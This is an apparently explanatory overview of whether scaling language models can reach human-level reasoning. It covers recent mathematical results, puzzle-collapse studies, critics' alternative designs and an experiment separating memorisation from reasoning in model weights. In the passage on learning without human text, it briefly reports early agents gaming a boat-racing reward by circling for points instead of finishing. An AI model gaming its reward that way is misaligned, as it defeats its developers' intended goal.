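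In mathematics, judging the results no longer depends on estimating how hard the problems are, because experts had failed to solve them for decades. One result concerns the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Another concerns the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices, which grows as a power of *n*. Decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to be 2. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026) recounts how OpenAI published a faster method in October and a matching lower bound in November, which together prove that the exponent is exactly 2.25.

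In a third case, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding the network with the lowest total weight that connects a set of points. Whether such an algorithm existed had been an open question for decades. In Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), they credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra, a released model, and say their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify them.

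These proofs are strong evidence that models can reason well beyond their training examples. But a model working on a research problem can use everything it learned about the subject in training, so the proofs do not show that models can reason without knowledge.

### Where the record is weaker

Progress is less even on AI research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents independently completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

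That 46% compares with METR's finding of about 50% on tasks that take up to 27 hours. The gap is large, most likely because METR's headline tasks come with clear instructions and checkable answers, while a researcher's request may have neither. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success. The horizons he derived from general capability scores were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. His ratios depend on how he converted scores into horizons, but the simpler comparison with METR's finding also shows a large gap.

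Models are weaker still at judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The TASTE test measures something closer to scientific taste. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, while the estimate for people was 77%. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) reports a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. With only 92 pairs, guessing would often score anywhere between 40% and 60%, so the test can't establish that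 the newer models got worse. But the results show no sign of the improvement seen in mathematics over the same months.

A system that proves theorems beyond the reach of most mathematicians but chooses between research proposals about as well as chance is above human level on one kind of reasoning and below it on another. Reinforcement learning could explain this pattern, because a computer can check a proof or run a program and reward the model at once, whereas the value of a research direction may take years to become clear.

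### Which changes brought the gains?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. This makes it possible to separate the two stages. A Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists OpenAI's losses next to scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale:

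| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a larger model, predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o but predicted text almost exactly as well, so its gain must have come from what happened after pretraining. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

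However, the same fall in loss doesn't always bring the same gain in capability. If every fall in loss had brought as many points per unit of loss as GPT-4.5's did, the drop from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have added about 50 points. The actual gain was 27, including whatever better post-training added. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan as saying that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

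Ivanov estimated how much of the progress in open-weight models didn't depend on better pretraining. He predicted the capability scores of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 from their release dates and their base models' log-perplexity. With perplexity held fixed, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that pace would have continued without better pretraining (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov isn't sure that this share applies to the closed labs. OpenAI's history suggests that the share changes over time, from nearly all of the progress before 2026 to much less afterwards.

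The other half includes reinforcement learning, longer chains of thought and better software around the model, whose effects are hard to separate. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, reasoning tokens and more computation per answer all arrived within the same few months. Progress sped up around then on three of its four measures. It did not speed up on the fourth, which used WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such tight conditions. Part of the gain may therefore be skill at using tools and many attempts, which WeirdML V2 would not show.

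METR researchers proposed a similar hypothesis on 5 December to explain why OpenAI's loss broke its trend in 2026 while general capability scores did not. According to Techkoll, they suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. In their account, OpenAI's models improved greatly at this while loss was flat and later gained more from better prediction, so the combined trend could have stayed smooth.

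Data's contribution is the hardest to measure. New data and practice tasks mattered a great deal for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but the leading closed labs say little about their own. Raschka expects some future gains to come from mundane choices, such as how much code to include in the training data.

### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales badly

In October 2025, Ord estimated how much a model's reasoning improves with each increase in reinforcement learning. He started with two OpenAI charts showing how o1, the company's first reasoning model, scored on the AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Letting the model think 100 times longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

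Scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, by about 30 points for each tenfold increase in thinking and about 16 for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 100 times as much compute for thinking, or about 10,000 times as much for training. Data for o3 fitted this pattern, with the score rising from about 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold from the start of o1's training.

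Ord then compared this with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more compute. Earlier estimates suggested that a hundredfold increase in training compute has about the same effect as a thousandfold increase in the compute used for thinking. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, matching one GPT-sized step would take about a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

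Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap only because they started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds only 9% of the pretraining cost. Once the two cost the same, as xAI's July 2025 launch chart suggested they did for Grok 4, a tenfold increase raises the total cost 5.5 times, from 2 units to 11. Ord concluded that labs might be able to afford one more jump after GPT-5, but that the cheap gains would then end. Labs would then have to rely on having models think longer, which adds cost every time someone uses them.

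Progress in reasoning did not slow in the following year. Time horizons kept doubling every few months, and frontier models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 70% in eight months. Ord had also thought pretraining had stalled. That was a fair description of OpenAI at the time, but the company's pretraining loss began to fall sharply a few months later.

None of this refutes the slope he measured. The slope came from one company's models and a particular set of methods, and checking it again would require newer training curves, which labs usually keep confidential. The weak point in his argument is the step from "more of the same reinforcement learning is expensive" to "progress will become expensive", because a better method gets more from the same compute. His view that reinforcement learning mainly teaches models to use longer chains of thought has held up better, since in METR's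 December hypothesis, how well models use extra tokens also plays a large role. The cost of running models has grown too. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026.

### Scaling or new methods?

The evidence so far supports the claim that today's designs can keep getting better at reasoning, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that more compute would have been enough without changes in method.

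Anthropic's disclosures are the clearest evidence that compute alone does not explain AI progress. In the 机器之心 report, company co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, often far fewer. Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability to better algorithms. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it found at Anthropic. dprkay still sees a jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a rate of improvement about 1.6 times the old one, and finds that this fits the public chart quite well. Size probably still helps, even if it didn't change the trend.

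But labs also use compute to find the better algorithms. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because labs use it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as well as for the final training run. Counting only the operations in that final run leaves out most of this compute. Scaling compute across all these uses may have been essential to Anthropic's progress in 2026, even though ever larger training runs did not drive it.

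The jump from GPT-4o to o3 shows how closely new methods and scaling are tied. In 2024 OpenAI introduced a new method, training a model by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, and then scaled it up. Scaling the older method had produced GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower than o3. Yet the new method did not need a new architecture. It let the same kind of network run for more steps, starting from a base model that predicted text no better than GPT-4o's. Running for more steps is also how chain of thought gets around the theoretical limit on what a network can compute in a single pass.

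OpenAI plotted its losses against dates. Raschka would like to see them plotted against training compute, which could settle much of the question of what caused the improvement. If the 2026 models lay on the same curve as the earlier ones, the improvement would have come from more compute. If they lay well below it, most of the improvement would have come from better methods or better data.

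## What do critics say the current approach lacks?

Some of the best-known AI researchers accept that language models have improved enormously but doubt that scaling them further will produce human-level reasoning. Their objections differ, and evidence that answers one often doesn't answer another. For example, a model that never made a mistake on a long puzzle might still misjudge how a stack of plates will fall.

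### Long and unfamiliar problems

The objection with the most data behind it is that models match patterns from their training text, so they fail when a problem is longer or less familiar than those in that text. The most famous test of this objection is *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four colleagues at Apple published in June 2025. They distrusted standard mathematics problems because models may have been trained on them, so they used four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step.

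One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the lists. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

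Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the puzzle almost every time with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and with more, their accuracy fell to about zero. As they neared that point, they wrote out less reasoning, though they were well below their output limit. Putting the solution method in the prompt made no real difference, although following a method should be much easier than devising one.

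Within days, Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Claude Opus largely wrote, that some versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. In this puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. With a three-person boat this is impossible for six or more pairs, so the models had scored zero on versions that can't be solved. Apple dropped those cases from its revised paper and noted that the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

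In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable crossings. It reliably got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat but struggled with four or five pairs in a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. So the difficulty of this puzzle doesn't come from the number of moves.

The Hanoi results don't fit well with Lawsen's other argument, that models ran out of space or stopped to keep their answers short. By Lawsen's own estimate of 10 tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, but the collapse came at seven or eight. Shojaee and colleagues also found that, with eight disks, models typically made their first wrong move around move 40 of 255, so they were making mistakes rather than stopping early. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, Gemini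 still failed at around eight disks.

A better explanation is that small errors build up. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suppose that attention is always slightly off, that the errors add up over the text, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which a plausible error can go. When *q* is 2 it simplifies to

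accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (*r* *c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task. For illustration, let *r* be 0.0001 and *c* the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi:

| Disks | Moves | Accuracy from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 63 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 46% |
| 8 | 255 | 14% |
| 9 | 511 | 4% |

In the formula, each extra disk roughly doubles the solution's length, and the accumulated error makes accuracy fall fast enough to look like a sudden collapse of reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 prompts on eight repetitive tasks. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one. It doesn't obviously explain every oddity in Apple's data, such as Claude making its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten.

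Catching slips helps models complete long tasks. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had small models complete a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves without a mistake. Each model call covered one move, and the system sampled answers until one was *k* votes ahead of every other answer. If a model picks the right move 99% of the time and has one tempting alternative, requiring a four-vote lead reduces the chance of a wrong move to about 1 in 100 million, so a million moves succeed about 99% of the time. But people had already divided the task into steps, so the result shows reliable execution and provides little evidence about planning.

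Another remedy is to let the model write a program. Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and in a small number of trials they nearly always succeeded. The puzzle is a textbook exercise, though, so they may have remembered the program. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, removed that possibility by generating random logical rules, each made of many terms. The task needs no outside knowledge. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 examples, and it has to work out what the known terms contribute to each example, cancel that contribution and identify the next term from 220 candidates.

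| Known terms | Sol 5.6 alone | Sol 5.6 with code | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

In a follow-up with smaller models, Koplow and colleagues left a successful program visible to the models but no longer let them run it. Accuracy fell below 1%. The models could write the method down but could not carry it out by themselves.

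Longer reasoning doesn't reliably help either. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how far models could count. One frontier model counted correctly up to 317 items, apart from a few slips, and then failed abruptly. Among the 77 models that could run with reasoning on or off, turning it on used a median of 224 times as many tokens, but the median gain in how far a model could count was zero. In theory, a chain of thought makes counting easy at any length, so these models were not using theirs reliably.

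Stronger models do solve more complex puzzles before they fail. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) covers nine kinds of puzzle, and GPT-5 Pro reached higher levels than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on most of them. Models got furthest on the Tower of Hanoi. They failed at lower levels on satisfiability and the Rubik's Cube, where each step offers more choices or has to meet more conditions.

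Song, Han and Goodman (2026) make a broader version of the objection in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey of earlier studies. They separate failures "intrinsic" to the architecture from weaknesses in particular fields and from answers that change when someone rewords the question. For example, they say some sensitivity to the order of information arises because each token can draw only on earlier ones. Song says in Live Science's *'Not how you build a digital mind'* that scaling alone probably won't fix every failure and that human-level reasoning may need new architectures. In the same article, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute goes further and calls step-by-step reasoning a trick, since the model is still predicting the next token.

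Nanni describes the mechanism correctly, but it doesn't limit the result, because writing out steps provably increases what a transformer can compute. Much of the survey's evidence comes from older models such as GPT-4 and o1-mini, and it counts failure to infer rules from a few examples as fundamental. Later models have nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, which tests exactly this ability. As far as is known, these models are still transformers, so the failure does not appear to be intrinsic to the design.

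By December 2026, the objection that models fail on unfamiliar problems had become hard to defend for mathematics and code, where models had solved problems that defeated experts for decades. The objection that they fail on long problems still holds for models working without tools. How much that matters depends on what one wants to know. Shojaee and colleagues exclude tools for the reason a teacher might ban calculators, to see what the student understands. A person can't reliably work through the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi in their head either, but most people could do it with real disks and patience.

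### Text and the physical world

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the field is training models to predict the wrong thing. According to 凤凰网's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said in Seoul on 12 October that the next breakthrough would not come from large language models. He argued that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself everywhere or a robot that does a new task without training. Predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics because their sequences are predictable, but most events in the physical world are much less predictable.

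His alternative is a world model, a system that predicts the consequences of actions. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in an AI publication named after the architecture, describes the design he favours, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Suppose the system sees one moment of a video and has to predict the next. A model that predicts pixels must guess where every leaf on a tree will be. JEPA instead turns each moment into a shorter, more abstract vector and predicts the second vector from the first, so it can leave out the leaves and keep the approaching car. (Training also has to stop the system from giving every scene the same vector, which would make prediction perfect and useless.)

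Meta's V-JEPA 2 provides some evidence for this. A robot using the model followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. V-JEPA models are built from transformer layers, so LeCun objects mainly to the training objective and the data, and much less to the network.

Evidence is mixed on whether next-token prediction can produce a world model. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. In a later experiment, a transformer trained on New York driving directions predicted the turns almost perfectly, but the map implied by its internal state contained nonsensical routes.

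The comparison with teenage drivers is also better evidence that machines learn inefficiently than that they learn from the wrong material. Waymo's cars learn from real and simulated driving and have covered more than 200 million real miles, yet they still make mistakes that no competent driver would. If a system with the right kind of data could learn from the physical world in only a few hours, Waymo would not need so many miles.

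World models are still at an early stage. Oliver Cameron, who runs the start-up Odyssey, told Transformer that they are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Suitable training data, ideally first-person video of ordinary chores, is also much scarcer than text. LeCun may well be right about robots, but he concedes mathematics and programming to language models, so it remains unclear how much abstract reasoning those models can achieve without a good grasp of physics.

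### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, objects to treating high scores as a measure of intelligence. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills. With enough practice data, a lab can train a system to do almost any task well, so skill alone doesn't show how well the system would handle something it hadn't practised. His organisation, ARC Prize, still holds a version of this view. Its *Leaderboard* plots score against cost and describes true intelligence as solving problems efficiently.

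(A harsher Chollet remark also keeps returning, that OpenAI had set progress towards artificial general intelligence back by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated it in October 2026. Chollet made it in 2024, before the first reasoning models, so it is a poor guide to what he thinks now.)

Chollet meant his tests to be hard to pass through extensive training alone, and models have now done very well on them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000, in game-like environments whose rules it had to discover. Later models have scored higher. These results count as learning new skills on the spot, and they make it very hard to maintain the strong version of the objection, that language models only retrieve stored solutions.

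The critics' point about efficiency still holds. Running the systems costs a lot for games that people can solve, and even a low running cost would leave out the cost of training. A lab can also generate thousands of similar games and train on them without seeing the hidden ones. The score then reflects both general ability and practice at this style of puzzle, and outsiders can't tell how much of each. New test formats help because the first scores come before anyone has practised for them, but with ARC-AGI-3 that benefit lasted only about six months.

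### How much data people need

Ilya Sutskever helped start the age of scaling, first with the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012 and then as a co-founder of OpenAI. In a November 2025 interview, he argued that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes superb at contests, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. Transformer quotes his conclusion that AI is in an "age of research again, just with big computers".

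AI systems are trained on far more data than people learn from. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 150 million words. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was trained on 45 trillion tokens, about 300,000 times as many. A new driver in Florida needs 50 supervised hours, perhaps 1,500 miles at an average of 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven over 100,000 times as far.

These comparisons leave out what people start with. A teenager learning to drive has spent 16 years watching things move, with a brain that evolution had already shaped for the purpose. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. That would explain why they learn to drive quickly but are very bad at predicting how proteins fold. It would not explain why they can learn programming or algebra,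 which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them specifically.

Poor data efficiency also doesn't imply that a model's abilities will stay limited. A lab needs to train a model only once and can then copy it freely, so even a very slow learner is practical if there is enough to learn from. Mathematics and programming provide enough, because a computer can produce endless problems and check the answers. The objection is strongest where this isn't possible, as in choosing between research proposals, where models still do little better than chance.

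### Frozen weights

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, so unlike a person, it doesn't get better at a job by doing it unless someone updates it or gives it notes. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, goes further, arguing that a model with fixed weights can recombine what it has stored but can't form truly new concepts.

The usual reply is that a model can learn within its context window. The software around it can also save notes and show them to the model later, as the standard set-up for ARC-AGI-3 does with notes the model chooses to keep. GPT-6 Astra's score there shows that a frozen model can discover the rules of an unfamiliar game and use them. Cao's stronger claim is hard to test, but the new mathematical proofs are evidence against it, at least if a new proof method is a new idea.

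A model's notes suit facts and explicit rules better than skills that nobody can put into words. A person who has only read notes on playing the violin can't yet play it. The model also has to reread its notes every time. Developers can retrain a model on what it did in use, but they do this between releases and risk damaging its existing knowledge.

In December 2026, the objection still describes deployed language models accurately, but it is less clear that the lack of continual learning limits how well they reason. An expert who forgot each day's work overnight would be frustrating to work with but might still be an excellent mathematician. Continual learning would help most with work that takes months in one organisation. However, a system that constantly rewrote its own weights would no longer fit the definition of current architecture.

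### Symbols, code and proof checkers

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since long before ChatGPT that neural networks need to be combined with a system that handles symbols. A symbolic system can apply a rule to any value, so a program that multiplies two numbers works even for numbers nobody has ever multiplied. A neural network learns multiplication from examples and tends to make more mistakes as the numbers get longer.

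In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) cited a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got many multiplications right but also many wrong, and Marcus objected that a close answer in arithmetic is still wrong, since 47,323 × 19,223 is always 909,690,029. Models have changed a great deal since 2023, but the collapse that Koplow and colleagues measured in Sol 5.6 and Opus 4.8 is the same kind of failure, in which exact computation becomes unreliable as length increases.

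Their remedy is also the kind Marcus recommends. A Python interpreter is a symbolic system, and so is Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. A language model that writes code, runs it and uses the results to correct it is therefore a hybrid of neural and symbolic parts. Complete systems now largely follow Marcus's recommendation, although most labs would describe this as giving the model tools.

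Some researchers want to integrate language models more closely with other systems. Cao's start-up, Unreasonable Labs, aims to combine them with a graph of concepts that keeps changing after deployment. In an early demonstration, when asked for a strong, flexible and light sheet, its system proposed a layered lattice modelled on a butterfly's wing. Claude Opus 4.8 produced something similar when Transformer's writer and editor gave it the same problem. Scientists had also been publishing on such lattices for decades, so the demonstration doesn't show an ability that ordinary models lack.

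*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, provides better evidence that symbolic methods have something to add. Their program, AlexNot, has no neural network and instead searches for short programs that explain the examples in an ARC puzzle. It solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public set at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the previous year's contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either alone. That is still a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's score, though contest entries have to run on limited hardware.

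Researchers still disagree about whether symbols belong inside the network or in an external tool. If an external interpreter is enough, scaling can continue with today's networks and better tools. Marcus's case would be stronger if models failed to write a program when a problem called for one, or wrote the wrong one. In Koplow and colleagues' test, the stronger models almost never made either mistake, but the test's problems are well defined, and many real problems are hard because nobody has stated them in a form that a program could solve.

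### Learning without human text

Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods which use more computation usually beat methods built on human insight. Supporters of scaling often quote it, but Sutton and his former student David Silver use it to criticize training on human text. They argue that a model trained this way still relies on human insight, and that a more powerful learner would find things out by acting and seeing what happens.

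Sutton and Andrew Barto described one way to do this in the 1980s, temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps an estimate *V* of how well things will go from each situation *s*. After an action brings a reward *r* and leads to a new situation *s*′, it adjusts the old estimate:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + α [*r* + γ*V*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ sets how much the future counts. Suppose a player rates a position at 0.5, makes a move and rates the new position at 0.7. With α = 0.1, γ = 1 and no immediate reward, the first position's rating rises to 0.52. This method doesn't need a teacher to supply the right answer, and the brain's dopamine system appears to use much the same one.

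The best precedent is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that Silver's team at DeepMind built in 2017. It was given the rules but no human games. For each position, its network produced a probability for each move and a forecast of the winner. A search used these to look ahead, and usually found better moves than the network alone. Training then adjusted the network to better predict the search's choices and the actual winner, and the improved network made the next search better. The program began with random play, and after three days it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero extended the method to chess, where it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs.

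Silver left DeepMind in 2026 and in April raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that aims to reach superintelligence this way.

Andrej Karpathy replies from his experience with Universe, a project in OpenAI's early years that tried to train agents from scratch to use websites with a keyboard and mouse. In an October 2025 interview, he said the attempt came far too early. The agents pressed keys more or less at random and almost never earned a reward, so they had almost nothing to learn from. In his view, they lacked the representations that pretraining on text now supplies. A model that already has representations of buttons, forms and bookings can succeed by chance often enough to improve.

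Simple arithmetic supports Karpathy's argument. If a task takes ten correct choices in a row and each has 100 options, random behaviour succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. Go avoids this problem because even two random players finish a game and one of them wins, so every game gives the system a result to learn from. Go also has exact rules, so a computer can simulate millions of games. Most human work has neither advantage. Someone also has to define the reward, and a poor choice can train the wrong behaviour. Early OpenAI agents rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly collecting them without finishing the race.

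Silver's plan could still work, because a rich simulated world might provide easier tasks first and harder ones later. But nobody has yet shown a system that learned to reason generally this way, while pretraining followed by reinforcement learning has produced the strongest reasoners so far. The dispute also bears on whether a model must give up factual knowledge to reason well. AlphaGo Zero reasons superbly about Go without any human knowledge of the game, but it can't reason about anything else. If Karpathy is right, a model may have to learn from a vast body of text, even if it could later do without most of the facts in it, as his proposed cognitive core assumes.

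### The search for new designs

Investors have put large sums into the critics' companies. LeCun left Meta in 2025 to build world models at AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion and, according to Transformer, has no plans to earn revenue. World Labs, the start-up of the computer-vision researcher Fei-Fei Li, raised $1 billion in 2026. Unreasonable Labs has raised much less, $13.5 million.

The big labs are also looking for new architectures. OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, from Google DeepMind to study them. DeepMind announced large world models of its own in early 2025, and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, thinks there is about an even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. It makes sense for a company that spends tens of billions on scaling to spend a little on alternatives, so this research is weak evidence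 that scaling is failing. But the best model of 2028 could use a different architecture as a result, even if today's would have been good enough.

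## Are facts and reasoning stored separately inside a model?

Karpathy's cognitive core would be easiest to build if a trained model kept its facts and its reasoning in separate weights, because a developer could then delete only the facts. Real models separate the two less cleanly. Researchers have found weights that matter a great deal for reciting text and very little for logic, but arithmetic also depends on many of these weights, and recalling the best-known facts hardly depends on them.

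These findings come mainly from an experiment at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) sorted some of a model's weights by how widely they were used across its training text, removed the least widely used and tested what the model could still do.

### Finding the weights that few texts use

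The method relies on the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Changing a trained model's weights slightly in some direction, which means adjusting many of them at once in fixed proportions, usually raises the loss on a given text. The loss is sharply curved in that direction if a tiny change raises it a lot, and flat if the change barely affects it.

The loss on a single memorised text tends to be sharply curved, because a small change to the model's weights is enough to break a word-for-word recitation. But each memorised text relies on its own directions, while the model uses its machinery for grammar or for following an argument on almost every text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for one text in 10,000 and zero for the others. Its average curvature is 0.01, whereas a direction with a curvature of 1 for every text averages 1. When the loss is averaged over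 a large body of text, memorised content should therefore lie in the flat directions.

Merullo and colleagues turned this idea into an edit with four steps:

1. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model. At each matrix of weights in the feed-forward parts, they recorded the vectors going in and the gradients coming back, which measure how the loss would respond to a change in the matrix's output.
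2. They estimated the curvature from these records. An exact calculation would need a number for every pair of weights, which is hopeless with billions of weights, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. It finds the main directions among the inputs and among the gradients separately, and gives each one a strength, μ for inputs and λ for gradients.
3. They rewrote each matrix as a sum of components, each connecting one input direction *j* to one output direction *i*. The estimated curvature of a component is λᵢμⱼ.
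4. They kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set all the others to zero.

The method doesn't need a list of the texts the model memorised, although the team used known examples of memorised text to choose which layers to edit. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and published training data, they chose three of the 32 layers, about three quarters of the way up.

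### What the edit removed

| Task (OLMo-2 7B) | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorised training text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Reciting famous quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Trivia from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
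| Ordering five objects from clues | 40.4% | 40.4% | 100% |
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Tracking three shuffled objects | 34.8% | 37.2% | 107% |

For the first row, the model saw the start of a passage it had memorised and had to continue it exactly for dozens of tokens. The quotations are a tougher test because the team had not used them to choose the method's settings. In a 1-billion-parameter version of the model, recitation fell from about 98% to 3% on training text and 28% on quotations. The edit also made the larger model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its average loss by about 0.18.

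One word problem shows how specific the damage to mathematics could be, because the edited model set it up correctly but got the sum wrong. The problem was to find the total number of sheep when Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and the edited model wrote the same working, with 80 sheep in Charleston, 160 in Toulouse, and a total of 20 + 80 + 160. The original model answered 260, and the edited one answered 220.

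Similarly, in the two trivia rows, the model lost 13 points when it had to remember the answer but only 4 when it could read the answer in an article, so most of the damage was to recall rather than to understanding the question.

The logic results are somewhat weaker than they look. Tracking shuffled objects is the cups problem in another form, and with three objects, guessing gets 33%. OLMo-2 scored barely above that before the edit, so it had almost no skill to lose. In the paper's example of improved logic, the edited model gets the right answer by luck. It concludes that "False or not (True) and False" is false, but on the way it evaluates "False or not (True)" as true, the same mistake the original model made. The ordering task and a puzzle about who is lying are better evidence. Guessing gets 20% on the first, where the score stayed at 40.4%, and 50% on the second, where it went from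 82.4% to 82.8%.

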